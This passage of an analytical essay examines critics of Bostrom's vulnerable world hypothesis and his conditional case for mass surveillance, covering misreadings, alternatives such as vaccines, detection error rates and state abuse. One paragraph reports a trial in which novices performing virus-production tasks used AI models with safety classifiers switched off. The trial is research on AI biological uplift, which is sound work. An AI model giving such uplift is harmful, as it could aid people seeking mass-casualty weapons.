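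Torres rejected much of this criticism as misreading. Posting on the forum as philosophytorres, Torres told one critic that "virtually every point here misrepresents what I wrote", in a comment that did not specifically address surveillance. Torres gave a more useful answer to Balwit on another matter, saying that the target was the view Bostrom had set out, not his personal beliefs. But this does not justify the paraphrases of the surveillance paper. Bostrom's disclaimers appear in the same text as his reasons, so a critic of the view set out there has to report them too.

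### Whether the reader's impression matters more

A different answer to the defenders came at the end of 2021, when Carla Zoe Cremer announced a paper she had written with Luke Kemp in the forum post *Democratising Risk* (Cremer, 2021). The paper criticized the study of existential risk for lacking a rigorous and safe methodology, and described Bostrom as arguing for the need for "extreme, ubiquitous surveillance and policing systems". One forum reader called this description misleading, because Bostrom was unsure whether his hypothesis was true and had discussed the dangers of surveillance at length. Another read him as giving a pro tanto argument that holds if the hypothesis is true, but remarked that many of its proponents seem to think the hypothesis is likely.

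Cremer, who posts as CarlaZoeC, replied that what matters is "how readers perceive his work and who the readers are", not whether Bostrom was speculating or wanted to build the system. Cremer pointed out that Bostrom had published in a policy journal with a box of policy implications, that his Aeon article closes by addressing people with influence, and that he had centred public appearances, including one at the TED conference, on turnkey totalitarianism without framing it as one hypothetical solution among others.

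Cremer's view is not wholly independent of Torres's. Cremer, writing as CarlaZoeC, says that Torres and Kemp wrote a very early draft of the paper before Cremer joined the project in December 2020. The collaboration with Torres ended because of disagreements over tone and content, and because Torres had already published major parts of the draft as a short book, apparently the one Belfield answered. Cremer describes the final paper as an entirely different work.

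The point about the policy box is sound, though the journal may have required the box. Bostrom writes in the body of the paper that his considerations need further analysis before they can yield "any definitive policy implications". An official who read only the box would miss that caveat.

The Aeon article is more cautious than the original paper in several respects, and it supports Cremer less clearly. Bostrom and van der Merwe still say the hypothesis is an open question, and they offer no judgement on the balance of arguments. They leave out the pro tanto reason, the "more favourable" sentence and the remark that more risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting. They say of total surveillance and global governance that "none of this seems very appealing", and they call jailing a hundred innocent people for every plotter a violation of civil rights, which Bostrom did not do in the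 original.

The Aeon essay is bolder in two places. Bostrom had written in the paper that a surveillance system might be made "somewhat resistant" to misuse, and the Aeon essay drops "somewhat". In the paper's closing address to people with influence, fundamental changes may be the only way to achieve "a general ability" to stabilize civilization. In the Aeon essay, they might be the only way to stabilize it at all, which is closer to what Torres had written in Nautilus two years earlier.

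The best record of Bostrom's TED appearance is *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*, a report in Oxford's student newspaper, Cherwell. He spoke in Vancouver on 17 April 2019, some months before the journal published the paper. He acknowledged "huge downsides and indeed massive risks" and said he was "just pointing out" that surveillance and global governance might turn out to be the only ways to survive a black ball. On this evidence, he presented the idea as a hypothetical, contrary to what Cremer says about his public appearances.

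Cherwell nevertheless reported that Bostrom "argued in favour of mass surveillance" and suggested that we implement a system of freedom tags. The article also includes his correction that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance" but states what a general capacity to survive black balls would require. His correction describes the paper's conditional claim accurately but omits the pro tanto reason to favour surveillance, which he included in the published version later that year. Given that reason, "doesn't exactly" seems about right.

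A sympathetic forum reader who commented on a draft of the paper thought the Panopticon passage was clearly an extreme hypothetical, but said it "seems destined to be picked up and reported" as a policy recommendation, especially since Bostrom went on to estimate the system's cost and discuss its benefits. The reader suggested making the passage duller, but Bostrom kept details such as the freedom tags and the patriot monitoring stations.

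Other publicity also presented the analysis as a proposal. Curio, which offers audio recordings of articles, advertised its version of Bostrom and van der Merwe's essay by saying that developing "our current surveillance network" was among the options that could save humanity. Not all coverage did this. A summary of Kelsey Piper's *How technological progress is making it likelier than ever that humans will destroy ourselves* (2018) describes it as exploring the possibility of a vulnerable world, and a forum reader praised an early Financial Times report as very nuanced.

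Another participant in the debate over Cremer's post accused effective altruists of a "motte-and-bailey", which means advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. According to this commenter, they try to influence policy with philosophical writings, then insist that the writings are merely hypothetical when critics object. The commenter thought Bostrom should have either published in a philosophy journal, with a note that the work was not policy analysis, or written for policymakers and dealt properly with the history of totalitarian surveillance and the chance that such a system would itself become an existential risk. The commenter considered six sentences on the dangers too few for a policy article on global surveillance.

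That seems a reasonable standard, and Bostrom did not meet it. But this is a criticism of how he presented his argument, and we can't use Cremer's principle to determine what he argued. If writers should be judged by the impression they leave on readers, critics should be too. Many people will know the 2019 paper only through Torres, and when Torres omits the condition and the disclaimer, they come away believing that a leading philosopher has recommended mass surveillance.

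## Whether a vulnerable world would need total surveillance

Bostrom's defenders stress that his claim about surveillance is conditional, but this helps him only if the conditional is true. If it is false, people who accept it have a mistaken reason to favour surveillance. A government that already wanted surveillance powers could also use the supposed need for them to excuse repression.

Most of the detailed objections come from people who share Bostrom's concern about catastrophe. Catherine Brewer's *On the vulnerable world hypothesis* (2022) and Maxwell Tabarrok's *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* (2022) appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, and Tabarrok deliberately argued only in terms of existential risk. Ćirković co-edited a book on global catastrophic risks with Bostrom. The economist Robin Hanson begins his 2018 blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* by calling himself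 a big fan of Bostrom, though his objections do not depend on any view about the far future.

A vulnerable world would need total surveillance only if enough people were willing and able to cause devastation, no milder defence were adequate, and the surveillance could stop them without becoming a comparable danger.

### Willing and able destroyers

Brewer thinks Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, the 7,700 willing attackers in his argument, groups together people who need different treatment. Terrorists usually want something, so a government might negotiate with them. A cult that wants the world to end will not negotiate, but such people are rarer, and Brewer expects them to be less competent and less well connected. They are also dangerous only if they have the necessary knowledge and materials.

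These doubts are strongest when the technology is hard to use. Even incompetent attackers could build a bomb that needs only glass, metal and a battery. Bostrom also points out that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons, so at least some groups with extreme aims have been organized enough to try.

Brewer observes that terrible attacks already look feasible but don't happen. They may be harder than they look, the people who want them may be less able than we imagine, or existing precautions may work well. A forum commenter noted that the last explanation could favour surveillance, since the police may have caught plotters early by watching them. Brewer agreed that this would strengthen the case for more surveillance, but thought that some harms, such as the risk of totalitarianism, appear only once surveillance is very widespread.

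Hanson was sceptical that individuals and small groups are becoming more destructive, because he had not seen a data series showing it. He later added a remark by Anders Sandberg, whom Bostrom thanks for comments on the paper. Sandberg had plotted an index of how lethal weapons are and found that it rose steeply up to the hydrogen bomb. However, nuclear weapons were about as lethal per dollar as the AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

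This is a good reason to doubt that the world is already sliding towards easy mass destruction. It is weaker evidence about a sudden discovery, which might come with no trend before it. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sand. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire and would think one impossible. Once they understood enough chemistry, any of them could make a little oxygen and a spark, and start a fire that consumed everything in its path. The example shows only that a long safe record is compatible with a hidden vulnerability, and gives no reason to think Earth has one.

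Evidence about ability is easier to collect. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without guidance in a fully equipped laboratory on tasks that model the production of a virus from its known genetic sequence. About half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the leading AI models of the time with their safety classifiers turned off. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core set of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

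The difference is not statistically significant, and the result is evidence against the fear that mid-2025 models had enabled most novices to do such work. But so few people finished that the data are consistent with AI more than doubling the success rate, and the AI users were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The trial did not test trained biologists, and AI models have improved greatly since 2025.

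A low success rate is also little comfort if one success is enough. Nine of the 153 novices, or nearly 6 per cent, finished the tasks. If 7,700 determined people succeeded at the same rate, about 450 would finish. But they would first have to find a laboratory and materials, which Hong and colleagues supplied, and completing these tasks is not the same as making a weapon.

Torres did not share these doubts in 2019, when the Nautilus article took the threat from small groups seriously.

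### Vaccines, maps and the meaning of "black ball"

Bostrom reaches surveillance by ruling out the alternatives, and his critics think he does so too quickly. Ćirković would deal with dangerous technologies before anyone invents them, using a map of possible technologies like the "tech tree" in strategy games. The map would show which lines of research lead to black balls, so that people could leave them in the urn. He compares the understanding this requires to that of a good car mechanic, who knows how groups of parts work together and which ones tend to fail without knowing every part in detail. Some think the map would be impossibly complex, but he replies that experts have often been wrong about what is impossible. Orville Wright, for example, said that no flying machine would ever fly from New York to Paris.

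Wright's mistake is a reason not to dismiss the idea, but it does little to show that anyone could draw such a map. The map could also be dangerous, since would-be destroyers could use it to learn where to look. Nielsen suggests that with some recipes for mass destruction, knowing what to look for may be almost enough to find them. Even with a map, someone would have to keep researchers off the dangerous paths, and if the research needed only common equipment, that might itself require a great deal of surveillance.

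Tabarrok relies more on protection. Cheap vaccines, better protective equipment or genetic improvements to the immune system could defeat an engineered virus. Even against easy nuclear weapons, people might build blast-resistant buildings or live far apart. He argues that fast, widespread research makes the world safer because it brings these "antidotes" sooner. In 2019, Torres had also seen some hope in defensive technology.

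One forum critic objected that inventing an antidote is not the same as having it in place. An attacker may need to release a virus only once, whereas protection may have to work everywhere, all the time. Tabarrok answered that the outcome depends on relative cost. For example, a virus costing $5 per infection might call for a vaccine costing $1 per dose. That is a fair point about money, but even a very cheap vaccine takes time to make and distribute, and a fast-spreading virus might not leave enough time.

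Another commenter thought Tabarrok was not really disagreeing with Bostrom, who defines a black ball as a technology that devastates civilization by default. Under that definition, an invention that protective equipment would save us from is not a black ball. Tabarrok replied that surveillance is neither necessary nor sufficient against such a technology unless the definition assumes that it is.

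Bostrom's definition of a Type-1 vulnerability implies that, to be safe, the world must leave the semi-anarchic default condition in some respect while the vulnerability lasts, but not that everyone must live under surveillance. To support that further conclusion, Bostrom has to show that nobody can change people's motives enough and that narrower controls would fail, which are factual claims that could be false.

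The definition also leaves open how long the need would last. Bostrom says that a vulnerability closes once people can affordably prevent the technology from causing unacceptable damage. If a vaccine took ten years to develop, the world might need surveillance in the meantime, but the vaccine would then remove the reason for it. The danger depends on circumstances as well as on the invention. Nielsen notes that whether a molecule can start a pandemic depends partly on how well existing immune systems respond to it.

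The definition also does not help anyone recognize a black ball. Officials facing a new pathogen would still have to find out whether vaccines could stop it, and until then they could not say that surveillance was necessary.

Bostrom has a better reply. Vaccines are useless against bombs, so a government that does not know which danger is coming may want a defence that works against many of them. But surveillance has gaps too. Bostrom writes that its feasibility depends on how long an attack takes to carry out, how easily the actions can be observed, and whether they can be told apart from behaviour we do not want to prohibit. If someone could prepare an attack in ten minutes with ordinary kitchen ingredients, a freedom officer might see every step and still be too late to stop it.

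Even where surveillance is necessary, it might not have to be total. In his notes, Bostrom mentions a partial Panopticon in which only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" wear the tags, and the option of barring people who are only weakly suspected from dangerous equipment and materials. Brewer describes how police could compare encrypted phone records from several crime scenes and see only the numbers that appear at every scene. A commenter warned that Brewer's other alternatives, such as monitoring materials and internet use, might together come close to surveillance of everybody.

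The case for watching everyone is therefore strongest when the materials are widely available, no protection exists yet, the preparations can be observed, and the state does not know who the attackers will be. Bostrom's claim is plausible in these fairly special circumstances, but total surveillance is too broad a response to dangerous inventions in general.

### False alarms and missed plotters

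Even in those circumstances, the system would have to find a very small number of people. Suppose 7,700 of the world's 7.7 billion people are plotting an attack, and a detector catches 99 per cent of them but wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It would catch 7,623 plotters, miss 77 and produce about 7.7 million false alarms, so more than 99.9 per cent of the people it flagged would be innocent.

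That is about a thousand innocent people for each plotter caught. Bostrom expected a public that had seen cities destroyed to support locking up a hundred innocent people for each plotter, so even that public might balk at arresting everyone the software flagged. In his design, though, a human officer reviews each alert and might simply ask the wearer for an explanation. If the 7.7 million false alarms came in a single day and each officer could check 50, about 154,000 officers could review them all. The false alarms would be a serious intrusion, but they would not make the system unworkable.

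The missed plotters may be the greater problem. With easy nukes, 77 attackers who each killed 150,000 people would kill about 11.6 million. This would be horrific, but it is only 1 per cent of the death toll that Bostrom counts as civilizational devastation. If a single attacker could release a pathogen that killed billions, surveillance would have to catch every attacker.

| Share of plotters caught | Expected number missed | Chance of missing at least one |
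|---|---|---|
| 99% | 77 | Almost 100% |
| 99.99% | 0.77 | 54% |
| 99.9999% | 0.0077 | 0.8% |

These figures assume that all 7,700 make an attempt and that the detector's errors are independent. Long preparations would help the police, because each day would give them another chance to notice. But Brewer points out that people can easily fool image-recognition software, and attackers would have good reason to learn how. If one trick worked for many of them, the system would miss them all. Strict human review could also increase the number missed, since an officer who dismisses false alarms will sometimes dismiss a real one.

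Brewer also fears that a system that seemed to work would make people careless about other defences. A government that believed it could intercept every attacker might spend less on vaccines and emergency planning, and would then be badly prepared if one got through.

### Mission creep and the danger from states

A surveillance system that works might later be used for other purposes. Brewer argues that once a government has paid for the cameras, extending their use to other crimes costs little and looks attractive. A semi-authoritarian leader could use them against peaceful protest. Bostrom's argument covers only acts that nearly everyone condemns, and he hopes that structured transparency would limit abuse. But he also suggests that the Panopticon would pay for itself because it would be useful for regular law enforcement, which is the wider use that Brewer expects.

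Surveillance might also create more people who want to destroy civilization. Ćirković calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, and she later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković fears a vicious circle in which stronger policing leads towards totalitarianism, which radicalizes more people and so seems to make even stronger policing necessary. A novel is weak evidence for this, and the effect would be modest by Bostrom's own logarithmic reasoning, under which doubling the number of willing attackers from 7,700 to 15,400 would raise the risk by about 8 per cent. Ćirković concedes in a note that, if we are unlucky, something like the Panopticon could still be necessary.

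Tabarrok makes the most sweeping objection, that the state is itself one of the main dangers. Many of the deadliest events in history were massacres and famines that governments inflicted on their own people. A world government with the Panopticon would have to hold on to power to do its job, so it would have reason to crush dissent and prevent any innovation that might produce rivals. It would probably also keep nuclear weapons and build powerful AI. Haydn Belfield made a similar point in replying to Torres.

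Tabarrok adds that governments don't always solve the problems they have the power to solve. States could tax carbon or stop subsidizing wasteful farming, but concentrated interests often prevent them. This seems to be his strongest argument, because Bostrom's conditional is about what a surveillance system could do and gives little explanation of why its rulers would do it. Tabarrok is less convincing when he guesses that at least 15 per cent of people would strongly resist such a state and that executing dissenters could itself be a catastrophe. He gives no evidence for the percentage, and a state could suppress its opponents without killing most of them.

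One commenter replied that a state with immensely powerful AI would not need to kill dissenters, since they could not threaten it. Tabarrok answered that Bostrom does not assume such AI in his paper, and that it is almost a tautology that things would go well if a well-aligned superintelligence ran the world. Torres, who shared the fear of abuse, had suggested a superintelligent ruler in 2019, and Tabarrok's answer applies equally to that suggestion.

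Another critic of Tabarrok suggested strong surveillance of particular activities until the most dangerous period had passed. Tabarrok thought this would work only if someone could reliably take the powers back. He accepted that moderate international policing of the most dangerous technologies, as with nuclear weapons, might reduce some risks without creating a global police state. Bostrom concedes in a note that surveillance or global governance could in theory raise civilization's total vulnerability, for example if leaders with such powers became more prone to foolish decisions.

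Hanson worries about basing plans on such scenarios at all. He cites the legal saying that "bad cases make bad law", and doubts that anyone can sensibly weigh an extreme but unlikely disaster that calls for more governance against an equally extreme one that calls for less. Bostrom passes over the drawbacks of stronger governance because they are already well known. Hanson objects that a paper looking for new benefits should look for new dangers as well. If a black ball were clearly in sight, the disaster that calls for more governance would no longer be unlikely, and Hanson's worry would be much weaker. But Bostrom wants the option of building the system before that happens, when nobody can say which of the two disasters is more probable.
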